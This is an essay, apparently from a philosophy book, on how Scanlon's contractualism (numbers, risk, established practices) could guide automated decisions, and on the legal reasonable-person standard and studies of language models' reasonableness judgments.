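A schema can survive the test while people disagree about how to complete it. One version of the promising principle might count a sprained wrist as a serious need, and another might not. If the reasons favour one version, the answer was merely unknown, and we can find it with good judgment. If they don't, both versions survive. We can't tell which case we are in just from the fact that nobody could reasonably reject the schema.

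Vagueness is also a burden by Scanlon's own standards, though he could fairly say that any sensible morality leaves something to judgment. If two dispatchers read "serious need" differently, customers can't rely on their bookings any more than they could under a rule with too many exceptions. A slightly arbitrary cut-off, such as the category an ambulance service gives to a call, might therefore be harder to reject than a vaguer rule that a wise dispatcher would apply correctly in more cases.

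### Letting an established practice decide

An arbitrary cut-off is easier to defend when people already use it. The reason is Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices, under which it is wrong to violate a practice that people need and widely accept, as long as the practice is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome. Everyone has reason to object to the result that the practice prevents, so everyone has reason to reject a principle that permits violations. The Principle of Established Practices dates from Scanlon's 1998 book and underlies his view about protecting the ozone layer.

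Privacy is his main example. People would want some privacy whatever their society's customs, but they need conventions to determine what others may watch, read or find out, and different conventions could do this equally well. Once a convention is in place, someone who breaks it by reading another person's messages acts wrongly, even if no other harm results. A convention can thus determine which principle applies when comparing burdens does not.

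Suppose the airport has used P3 for years and people widely accept it. If a gap of 1 is too small to matter, P2 and P3 both survive, and the established practice gives people reason to stay with P3. But Cleo may say that P3 is *unnecessarily* burdensome, because she bears 6 and under P2 nobody would bear more than 5. To answer her, we still need to know how large a gap must be to matter. Established practice can therefore help us choose between surviving principles only after we have determined which ones survive.

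It doesn't help with Nagel's problem either, because rich and poor disagree about whether the established arrangement is fair. And a practice may have become accepted because of the people it suits best. Several flight rules might have been equally defensible when the airport opened, and the one in use may have been chosen because Asha and Ben were on the planning committee. Cleo can insist on the requirement that the practice be fair, but deciding whether it is fair takes another moral judgment.

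Scanlon also considers what people should do when they lack a practice they need. He thinks that quietly following one of several possible schemes is no better than doing nothing, and that people should instead say that a norm is needed and show that they are willing to comply with one, perhaps by setting a public example. Contractualism does not determine which norm they should adopt or exactly how much effort they owe. Scanlon compares this duty to what Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires people to do something towards an end without specifying what they must do or how much they must give up.

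Families have customs about who may tell whom about a secret cigarette, but there is hardly an established practice about what home robots may report. If several disclosure rules survive, a manufacturer that quietly installs one has not done what Scanlon asks. It should publish the rule and invite others to discuss it. It should also be careful about citing a practice that it created. If most homes have its robots and the robots have only one setting, widespread use of that setting doesn't show that people accept the rule.

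### What a machine may conclude

When several principles survive, the machine can rely on what they have in common. If every surviving rule lets a taxi firm break a booking for someone who is bleeding badly, and none lets it do so for someone who is bored, the software can decide both cases. A sprained wrist is harder because the rules disagree about it. The software may conclude that comparing burdens doesn't settle which rule to follow, and then look for an established practice. If there isn't one, the firm will have to pick a rule and should record in the log that it did.

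The software must apply the same surviving principle to every customer. P2 and P3 each passed on the assumption that the airport would follow it consistently. If the airport switched between them whenever it liked, Asha, Ben and Cleo would live under a third arrangement, in which nobody knew which nights would be quiet. The taxi firm's customers could object in the same way to software that applied whichever cancellation rule made the most money that evening.

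If no principle survives, the test has not yet shown whether the act is permissible. The cause may be a principle missing from the machine's list, a circle in its rankings, two burdens it can't compare, or a rejection rule stricter than anyone intended. The machine can check for the circle and report which comparisons are missing, but people will have to decide whether to change the rejection rule. In the meantime, it should follow a fallback rule that people chose beforehand. It should not assume that doing nothing is safe, because people could also object to inaction, such as keeping a car in the garage.

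In most programming languages, a check that every item on a list meets some condition returns true when the list is empty. A program that allows an act if every surviving principle permits it will therefore allow anything when no principles survive, and a program that forbids an act if every surviving principle forbids it will forbid everything. To avoid these errors, the programmer has to test for an empty list separately.

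A program that scores every burden on a single scale will seldom have this problem, since its finite list of rules will always include one whose largest burden is no greater than any other rule's. But it avoids the problem only because somebody gave Eli's pain a 7 and Dana's confinement a 6. Even if the two burdens can't be compared, the program will recommend quarantine every time, and its log will look the same as if the answer had been clear.

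## Numbers and risk: cases where versions of contractualism disagree

A designer can guarantee that a program always reaches a verdict without deciding which version of contractualism it follows. Scanlon and his followers agree that people may reject a principle only for reasons of their own. They disagree about whether five people's reasons can outweigh one person's when each reason is equally strong, and about whether someone exposed to a small risk of death has a small complaint or a large one. Scanlon has changed his mind about both questions since 1998, so an instruction to follow Scanlon would still be ambiguous.

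### Five swimmers and one

Suppose a rising tide has trapped six swimmers, five on one rock and one on another. They will all drown without help, and the lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Almost everyone thinks she should go to the five, though the philosopher John Taurek, who introduced the case, disagreed.

In 1998 Scanlon used pairwise comparison, which sets one person's reason for rejecting a principle against the strongest opposing reason of any other single person. In the lifeguard case the result is a tie, because each of the five can object to drowning if the lifeguard goes to the single swimmer, and he can make the same objection if she goes to them. None of the five can strengthen their own objection by citing the deaths of the other four, since those deaths don't happen to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lifeguard should perhaps toss a coin,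 since that gives everyone an even chance and any other principle gives somebody less. Taurek also favoured a coin toss. According to Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, his reason was that we show everyone equal concern only by giving each person an equal chance of being saved.

Scanlon tried to avoid this result with a tie-breaking argument. If there is one swimmer on each rock, their claims balance. Now suppose Carl is also on one of the rocks. If the lifeguard may still choose either rock, she may decide exactly as she would have without him. Carl can object that this gives his life no significance, so his presence should break the tie.

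Otsuka objected that Carl's reason for wanting to live is no stronger than the single swimmer's. It tips the balance only when combined with the reason of the person beside him, which the individualist restriction forbids. Scanlon now accepts this, and says that Carl's complaint about making no difference is really a criticism of pairwise comparison, not a further personal reason to reject the principle.

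Carl's complaint would not even show that the lifeguard must save the larger group. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that a weighted lottery would also let each person's presence make a difference. The lifeguard could, for example, give the five swimmers a five-in-six chance of rescue and the single swimmer a one-in-six chance. Reich, in *On Giving a Chance to Minorities*, defends a weighted lottery and mentions self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting either one person or a group. A car using the lifeguard's odds would hit the group of five one time in six.

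### Letting reasons counterbalance each other

Scanlon used to think the only problem was that contractualism couldn't explain an obvious verdict. He now thinks the problem is more fundamental, because a principle that ignores numbers also conflicts with the contractualist idea that principles must take everyone's reasons into account. In his 2025 paper he therefore drops pairwise comparison, which he calls the "strictly bilateral" interpretation. On this view, anyone who wants to reject a principle must consider all the opposing reasons, not only the strongest, but the grounds for rejecting it must still be that person's own.

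The single swimmer might want to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the five. But his reason for wanting to live is opposed by five equally strong reasons. He has to take account of all five, so they add up for him, as a father's several reasons for going home add up for the father. Following the philosophers Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar, Scanlon holds that equivalent reasons on opposite sides counterbalance each other. One of the five reasons counterbalances the single swimmer's, leaving four against him. He therefore can't reasonably reject the principle, and the lifeguard may save the five.

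It is harder to show that the lifeguard *must* save the larger group. Scanlon considers a case with A, B and C on one rock and W, X, Y and Z on another. The lifeguard must go to the four only if one of them can reject a principle that lets her go to the three. W's reason to want to live counterbalances A's, but B's and C's reasons remain. W can't add X's, Y's and Z's reasons to his own, because they are not his. So none of the four seems able to reject the principle.

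Scanlon's solution is to look at everything that would follow from rejecting the principle:

1. A, B and C would die, which gives W three reasons not to reject it.
2. X, Y and Z would live, and their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C.
3. No uncounterbalanced reason is left to oppose W's own reason, so it is sufficient for rejecting the principle.

X, Y and Z can each make the same argument, so the lifeguard must save the four. If Z were not there, the reasons of X and Y would counterbalance only two of the three opposing reasons. The third would counterbalance W's reason, so the lifeguard could go to either rock.

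This makes contractualist justification asymmetrical, because reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it do not. X, Y and Z make W's objection less burdensome without making it any stronger. Scanlon thinks this is right, since it would be odd if W had more reason to object to drowning because other people were on his rock. If the lifeguard saved the three, she would wrong each of the four individually.

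Scanlon's argument answers Otsuka, because W relies only on his own reason. But when everyone faces the same harm, the argument always gives the same verdict as counting heads. Someone can reject a principle that favours the other group whenever the rest of their own group is at least as large as the other group, that is, whenever their own group is larger. Scanlon admits that the argument may seem convoluted for such an obvious conclusion. Zhang's distinction between a rule's content and its justification helps to defend the argument. A rule may require a lifeguard to count people, and so to go to the same rock as a utilitarian would, even though its justification appeals only to the reasons of individuals.

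### An exchange rate between death and paraplegia

Scanlon's argument works only when the harms on both sides are the same. If rescuers can save either one person from death or a larger group from paraplegia, they have to decide how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. Scanlon doesn't give a number. He says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones, and points out that other theories have this problem too. Contractualists also have to ask whether any answer would be a moral judgment independent of contractualism.

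Suppose rescuers can save either one person from death or thirty others from paraplegia. Whoever sets the exchange rate between these harms decides who gets help. If twenty cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, any one of the thirty can reject a principle that lets rescuers save the one, because the other twenty-nine cases more than counterbalance the death. If it takes fifty cases, the person facing death can reject a principle that lets rescuers help the thirty.

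Scanlon says a group's lesser reasons can never jointly justify rejecting a principle. But in the first version of this example, one person's wish to avoid paraplegia was enough to reject one, because the others had already counterbalanced the death. The asymmetry affects who has the complaint, but many lesser harms can still defeat a greater one.

Two of Parfit's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate why even a fixed exchange rate may not be enough. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. We can spare Blue all her pain or spare the others all theirs, and Parfit thinks most people would help Blue. Now suppose that everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days. We can spare Blue all 100 or spare everyone 10. Parfit thinks it would clearly be wrong to help only Blue, although the choice is still between 100 days for one person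 and 10 days each for many. He concludes that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. Scanlon is inclined to agree that someone's reason for wanting relief can depend on how badly off they would be without it.

### The technician and the football viewers

Jones is a technician suffering electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Pairwise comparison easily protects him, but if reasons can counterbalance each other, the reasons of millions of viewers could together outweigh his.

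Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to protect Jones by forbidding all adding up across people. He argues instead that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that the viewers' reasons are not relevant to this one. The viewers want more than enjoyment. The television company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, and they may have planned their evening around it or, in some cases, paid for it. This puts the company in a position like Ruth's when she promised Owen a lift. Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers, so the company's obligation to them lapses, leaving nothing to add up. If a viewer who has an assurance has no claim that counts against Jones, neither does a stranger who would merely enjoy the match.

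The same interest can count in another decision. When the company schedules routine maintenance, it should choose a time when few people are watching. The need for maintenance doesn't cancel what the company owes to viewers, so their numbers matter here. A program therefore can't give fifteen minutes of football one fixed value. It needs a way to determine which interests count in each decision, which is a moral question.

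A critic could say that this argument still relies on pairwise comparison. Jones's pain may be sufficient reason to disappoint any one viewer, but that doesn't show it is sufficient to disappoint ten million. Scanlon answers that before adding up people's reasons, we have to decide whether we owe it to each person to consider those reasons at all. This answer protects Jones only if we can decide what we owe each person without knowing how many people are watching.

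### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

The lifeguard knows who will drown if she goes to the other rock. More often, people know that a policy will harm somebody but not whom. *Ex ante* contractualists judge each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone adopts the policy, and discount a possible harm by its improbability. *Ex post* contractualists judge complaints by how things turn out and count the harm in full.

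Suppose a city of a million people is considering new traffic-light software. Over ten years, every resident would spend slightly less time waiting but would have a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a collision that the old lights would have prevented. For simplicity, assume that exactly one resident will die and that nobody can predict who. As illustrative values, let each resident's saved time count as a gain of 20 and a death as a loss of 1,000,000.

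| Judged | Strongest complaint against the new lights | Strongest complaint against the old lights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1, for a one-in-a-million risk of death | 20, for lost time | Install the new lights |
| Ex post | 1,000,000, for the resident who dies | 20, for lost time | Keep the old lights |

Both rows have the same software, residents and values, but opposite verdicts. In 1998 Scanlon judged complaints ex post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon, now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

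### The case for ex ante, and the glass boxes

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a choice between vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and all of them must get the same vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death.

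*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) assigns perfect health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, which gives the risky vaccine an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Anyone thinking only of one particular child would choose it, whichever child that was. We could therefore tell every child, including the thousand or so we expect to die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. The ex post view instead recommends the vaccine that leaves every child with a paralysed leg, because each child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

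Rüger calls Frick's argument "very seductive" but rejects it because of an example about 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. A villain lets us choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person in it, or at the other 25, which will leave the people inside alive but disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will spare her, because her complaint is by far the strongest.

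If the boxes are instead opaque, any of the hostages might be in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, we should now let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why it should matter that we no longer know who that person is.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) proposes a version of the ex ante view that would avoid this result by discounting complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance. Somebody is already in the ordinary box and will certainly die if the villain shoots at it, so their complaint counts in full. If a truly random device were going to pick the victim after we decided, nobody would yet have a complaint that counts in full. The proposal handles the hostage case well, but Rüger doubts that objective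 chances exist and thinks a moral theory shouldn't depend on them. The proposal would also be hard to apply to traffic lights, because nobody can say how far a future collision is already settled.

### The case for ex post, and a fault that kills many people

Ex post contractualists say that not knowing who will suffer is no reason to discount the suffering. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. Only one person can remove the mine, and she would catch pneumonia doing so. If she leaves it there, it will injure one labourer, and the injury will be ten times as harmful as the pneumonia.

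If we give the pneumonia a value of 1 and the injury a value of 10, each labourer's one-in-a-hundred chance of injury gives them an ex ante complaint of only 0.1. On the ex ante view, the only person who can help is therefore permitted to stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau objects that we already know someone will suffer the whole injury, and that not knowing who it will be doesn't weaken that person's complaint.

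One objection to the ex post view is that it would forbid many ordinary activities. In a large city, driving will eventually kill somebody, however careful everyone is, and that person's complaint will be greater than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Steuwer raises a further problem, which is that it may be uncertain whether anyone will die. He argues that ex post contractualists should then discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that this person will be harmed. For example, if forty million people each face an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death, the chance that at least one will die is about 63%.

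Suppose the danger from the new traffic lights comes from a shared software fault instead of isolated collisions. The fault has a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring and would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is still one, and each resident's risk is still one in a million. But whoever ends up worst off now has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, so their complaint, discounted by that chance, falls from 1,000,000 to 10. That is less than the complaint of 20 for lost time, so an ex post program that discounted complaints in this way would accept lights that might kill 100,000 people, even though it would reject lights that were certain to kill one.

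Ex post contractualists could avoid this by adding up the small complaints of everyone the fault might kill. But Steuwer argues that they would then have trouble explaining why we may not add up the small complaints of the football viewers.

### Counting the risk as a burden too

Suikkanen proposes a compromise that judges principles by their outcomes but also counts living under a risk as a burden. If someone plays Russian roulette with another person's head and the gun doesn't fire, the victim still has a complaint. In the vaccine case, a child who gets the risky vaccine and dies can complain of death and of having faced a small risk of it. If the children get the other vaccine, each can complain of a paralysed leg and of having faced certain paralysis. The risky vaccine is the better choice if complaints about risk carry enough weight, although it seems odd to count the certainty of paralysis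 in addition to the paralysis.

Suikkanen says contractualists can adjust this weight to match any plausible view about when to favour the larger group. This protects his theory from counterexamples, but a programmer can't get a verdict from it until somebody has chosen the weight. The obvious way to choose it is to pick the value that gives the right verdicts, but that requires already knowing the right verdicts, so the program can't be used to discover them.

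Another of Frick's cases is a problem for both of the simpler views. A miner, Gareth, is trapped underground, and a mining company can pay either to rescue him or for safety improvements that would reduce every other miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Frick thinks the company should rescue Gareth if there are a hundred other miners, since the improvements would save only about two lives. If there are a million, the improvements would save about 20,000, and it is hard to believe that Gareth should still come first. But ex ante pairwise comparison favours him in both cases, because the improvements would reduce each other miner's risk by only two percentage points. Ex post comparison with Scanlon's old tie-breaker favours the improvements in both. Frick concludes that what we should do does not depend only on what we owe to each other.

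### Settings for a national traffic system

Suppose a government wants the same traffic software to manage roads used by ten million people, and tells the designer to follow contractualism. The new signal timings would save everyone a little time but cause about ten deaths. The software must also handle emergencies in which five people are dying at one crash and one person at another, and it can clear the road for only one ambulance. The table applies the reasoning above to both decisions, using the same values.

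| How the software judges complaints | Which ambulance gets a clear road | New timings |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, when the government adopts the system | The one going to the five | Accepted |
| Ex post, comparing people in pairs | Decided by a coin toss | Rejected |
| Ex post, with counterbalancing, if saved time counts against a death | The one going to the five | Accepted |
| Ex post, with counterbalancing, if saved time doesn't count against a death | The one going to the five | Rejected |

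In the third row, the time saved by 50,000 people offsets one death, so the time saved by ten million more than offsets ten. On the ex ante view, comparing people in pairs doesn't change the software's answer, because everyone has the same prospects. Each person is more likely to be one of the five than to be the one, and gains more from the new timings than they lose.

But this is true only when the government adopts the system. Once the crashes have happened, the person on their own has no chance of survival if the road is cleared for the other ambulance. Kamm describes a similar change in two ambulance policies compared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian, even if braking meant that five patients would die.

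Frick requires that each stage of a policy be justifiable to everyone when it is carried out. He introduced this condition to answer another objection to the ex ante view. A scheme that picked a few people at random for painful medical experiments might improve everybody's prospects, but nobody could justify the experiments to the unwilling subjects when they were about to undergo them. If the traffic software applied Frick's condition using pairwise comparison, the choice between the ambulances would again be a tie.

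Some philosophers doubt that contractualism is suitable for policies on this scale. Bognar, in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, argues against using it to decide on lockdowns and other restrictions in public health emergencies. A designer who uses it for the traffic system anyway must first settle at least seven things:

1. Whether to compare people in pairs, let their reasons counterbalance each other or hold a lottery, and with what odds.
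2. How many injuries of each kind counterbalance a death.
3. Which interests count in which decisions. Saved time might count when the software schedules roadworks but not when it chooses between ambulances.
4. Whether the same injury counts for more if the person is already badly off.
5. Whether to judge complaints ex ante, ex post or by some mixture, and how much weight to give to living under a risk.
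6. When to judge them, and what to treat as unknown. If the software could find out that one neighbourhood would suffer most of the deaths, its residents' prospects would no longer be the same as everyone else's.
7. What the government owes to the families of people who die. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. A designer who uses that view to approve the new timings will need some other reason to pay them.

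## The reasonable person in law

A designer who tells software to follow contractualism must first settle many disputed questions. In negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, courts ask whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Lawyers similarly disagree about what "reasonable" means, but courts decide cases anyway. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) proposes this standard as a guide for developing and testing AI models. The legal test is about how a person would act, whereas Scanlon's is about which principles people have sufficient reason to reject. But if courts can manage without an agreed definition, perhaps a machine can too.

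### Why Menlove's best judgment was not enough

In the summer of 1835, a Shropshire landholder named Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and people warned him repeatedly over five weeks. Menlove was insured, and when advised to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack caught fire, and the fire spread through his barn and stables and burned down two cottages belonging to his neighbour Vaughan.

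In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the trial judge told the jury that Menlove should have used the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be held liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They also argued that ordinary prudence was too uncertain a standard.

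The court rejected Menlove's proposal in January 1837. Chief Justice Tindal replied that Menlove's own proposal was the uncertain one. He said that a test based on each person's own judgment would be "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", because people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet. He added that juries had always been able to tell whether someone had been as careful as a prudent man.

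A contractualist could add that Vaughan bore the risk of Menlove's poor judgment and could do little about it. Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic similarly stops people from relying on their own peculiarities. The same applies to machines, so a taxi firm whose software leaves a customer stranded can't defend itself by showing that the software did what it calculated to be reasonable.

### Learned Hand's formula

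The best-known attempt to say what reasonable care requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee who looked after it had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

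The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Suppose winter tyres cost a taxi firm $200 per car. Without them, each car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash that the tyres would have prevented, and such a crash does $300,000 of harm on average. The expected harm, P times L, is $300, so the firm should buy the tyres. If the firm operates where snow is rare and the chance is 1 in 3,000, P times L is only $100, and the firm may do without them. According to *Reasonable Precaution*, the economic version of this test requires people to spend on safety until the next dollar would prevent less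 than a dollar of expected harm.

The formula is harder to program than it looks. Hand put no numbers into it when he decided the case, and he didn't think anyone could. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (Keating, 2015) quotes two of Hand's other opinions. In one, Hand called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", and useful at most for drawing attention to whichever factor matters most. In the other, he wrote that deciding how much care is due involves a "choice between incommensurables". A court can use the formula to identify what to consider, but it still has to judge how much each consideration matters.

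### Cheaper bills and a risk of death

Gregory Keating, an American professor of law and philosophy, defends the formula but rejects its economic interpretation, on which reasonable people act as a single rational person would if she bore the costs and benefits of a precaution. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, Keating (2003) grants that this seems "almost innocuous", because it weighs everyone's interests impartially. But someone who risks her own safety to save money gets the money, and nobody has made that trade when one person bears the risk and another gets the savings. For Keating, negligence law is about what precautions people owe each other, and it treats physical safety as especially urgent.

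The two readings can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a chemical plant could fit a safety valve for $12 million, which would cost each of its four million customers $3. Without the valve, each of the hundred people living beside the plant has a 1-in-100 chance of dying in a leak. Suppose also that the court values the one expected death at $10 million. On the economic reading, the plant doesn't owe its neighbours the valve, because $12 million is more than $10 million. On a contractualist reading like Keating's, we compare individuals' objections to each policy. No customer's objection to paying $3 is nearly as strong as a neighbour's objection to a 1-in-100 chance of death, so the plant should fit the valve.

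Most people would probably agree with the contractualist verdict here. But if the valve cost each customer $3,000, or the risk were one in ten million, someone would have to judge whether the burden was still too small to matter. The economic reading gives an answer in those cases, but only by assuming that enough small savings can outweigh a life.

### How courts decide without a definition

Courts can decide cases while this dispute continues. In one of the opinions Keating quotes, Hand explained that the law leaves the question of due care to a jury because its decision is most likely to match "commonly accepted standards, real or fancied". Jurors don't need a theory of reasonableness, and they usually don't have to give reasons. Their verdict settles the case because the law gives them that authority.

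Earlier decisions narrow the question. Before ruling on the *Anna C*, Hand reviewed about a dozen cases of barges and other vessels left unattended. Courts had blamed an owner whose bargee went ashore for breakfast while dockers were casting off ropes, but had excused one whose bargee was away overnight when no danger was apparent. Hand found no general rule in these cases and didn't try to make one. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to require a bargee to be on board during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. Other barge owners could follow that ruling without first defining "reasonable".

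Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay on board at night, because custom might settle that. Courts have disagreed about how much weight custom deserves. According to Keating, a Pennsylvania court held in 1890 that the ordinary usage of a business was the "unbending test of negligence", partly because it didn't want juries to dictate how businesses operate. Hand rejected this view in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom is now normally evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. Scanlon similarly respects an established practice only if it is fair and not unnecessarily burdensome.

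Legislators can also replace the standard with a specific rule, such as a speed limit. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that statutes and court decisions had been replacing the vague test of prudence with precise requirements since the time of King Alfred.

Even so, some cases remain evenly balanced. The person suing for negligence normally has to show that their case is more likely true than not, so a tie goes to the defendant. Sometimes the defendant has to prove something instead. The judges in Menlove's case relied on an older case about a man whose field fire had spread to his neighbour's land. A sudden storm might have excused him, but he had to show that there had been one. The home robot also favoured one side in a tie, because Ines wanted silence, but courts announce in advance who will lose a tie.

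Finally, a higher court can correct mistakes. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in which Hand had written about incommensurables.

These arrangements determine who decides, on what evidence and with what chance of review. They don't show that there was a fact about what was reasonable in a close case. Two juries could hear the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, and both would be binding. If a taxi firm's software treated two customers with identical bookings differently, the firm could hardly defend that to them.

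### Between the average and the ideal

Letting juries decide what is reasonable makes more sense if people share some idea of what that means. Kevin Tobia, an American legal scholar, ran three experiments to test whether people judge reasonableness by what is usual, what would be best, or both.

In the first experiment, 48 people said what quantity would be reasonable for each of 20 everyday items, such as the number of books a person reads in a year. Tobia compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals that other people had given in an earlier study. The reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items, and for 18 when he asked 59 people to imagine that they were answering in a legal setting.

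The third experiment used 13 quantities of the kind courts consider. Tobia divided 217 people into four groups and asked each group for the average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amount. For example, the mean answers for the delay before a criminal trial were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. The reasonable and legally reasonable amounts each fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 items. Only four or five would be expected if each answer were equally likely to fall below, between or above the other two.

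Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a mixture of the average and the ideal. The evidence is strong for the legal setting but weaker outside it. In the third experiment, when participants were asked what was "reasonable" without a legal context, the ideal alone predicted their answers almost as well as the ideal and the average together.

Jaeger (2021) found an even stronger influence of common practice. In four experiments, people's judgments of reasonableness consistently depended on what others did and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Juries may therefore give little weight to the cost-benefit comparison in Hand's formula. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the research is evidence against equating ordinary reasonableness with either cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral standard.

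Asking people what is reasonable may be a poor way to apply Scanlon's test, because their answers can depend on what is common. If the average wait for a trial doubled, people would probably start to call a longer wait reasonable. But a defendant in jail would have just as much reason to object to it as before.

### Language models in place of jurors

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, tested whether language models can predict such judgments. For *The Generative Reasonable Person*, he repeated three published experiments with models in place of people and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models remembered nothing from earlier sessions, so he could treat each session as a separate participant. In the first two experiments, he randomly assigned different versions of a story and checked whether the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's.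 He also had models play people of various ages, incomes and political views.

The first was one of Jaeger's experiments on negligence. On a 21-point scale, people judged the failure to take a precaution 4.98 points more negligent when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. For seven models playing assigned characters, common practice made a difference of 9.71 points and cost made a difference of 4.41. Common practice mattered more than cost to the models, as it did to people, but its effect was about twice as large as in people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large.

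In the second experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the shop assistant lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more when told that lie. Seven of eight models reproduced each half of this pattern, but the models' consent ratings were much lower overall. In the points version, they averaged 2.4 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for people.

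In the third, a company tells a customer there is no fee, then charges him a $2.99 fee that appears only in the small print. Like people, all eight models rated the fee most likely to be enforced by a court, less likely to have been agreed to by the customer, and least likely to be fair. Overall, five models were closer to ordinary people and three to people with legal training, but this split could easily be due to chance.

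Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 500 people Tobia's 13 legal questions and 12 new ones. About half the people gave reasonable amounts and half gave ideal ones. They also asked 26 models for reasonable amounts, 20 times per question. The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's answers but varied much less on most questions. For example, nearly every model said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies more.

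| Reasonable amount | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

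Patel and colleagues caution that they didn't design the questions to detect such a leaning. Some of the gap may come from models recalling legal rules, such as the American rule that generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may answer differently.

### Predicting a judgment and justifying it

Even a perfect prediction of what people call reasonable would not answer Scanlon's question of whether people could reasonably reject a principle. Most people expect a court to enforce the hidden $2.99 fee. That expectation doesn't weaken customers' objection to a principle that lets companies promise no fee and then charge one. They could reasonably reject it because they want to be able to rely on what companies tell them.

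Courts draw the same distinction when they consider custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard" does not excuse omitting them. A model trained to predict the judgments of Jaeger's participants would tend to excuse neglecting a precaution if everyone neglects it.

A jury's verdict binds people because the jury heard both sides and had authority to decide. A model that correctly predicts the verdict has no such authority, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. This is true even if the jury's opinion partly determines the answer in law, so that predicting it comes close to finding the answer.

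Predictions are more useful as evidence about what people expect. A model could estimate, for example, whether customers would take the taxi firm's automatic arrival message as an assurance, and the firm could check by asking some of them.

### Whose outlook the reasonable person has

In *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), the legal scholar Mayo Moran writes that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". Jewel (2019), an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, describes the traditional reasonable man as a male, a disciplinarian father and a judge. If they are right, a standard that appears to treat everyone alike may judge some people by habits and expectations they don't share. Moran's subtitle indicates that she wants an egalitarian reconstruction of the standard, so she seems to think it is worth saving.

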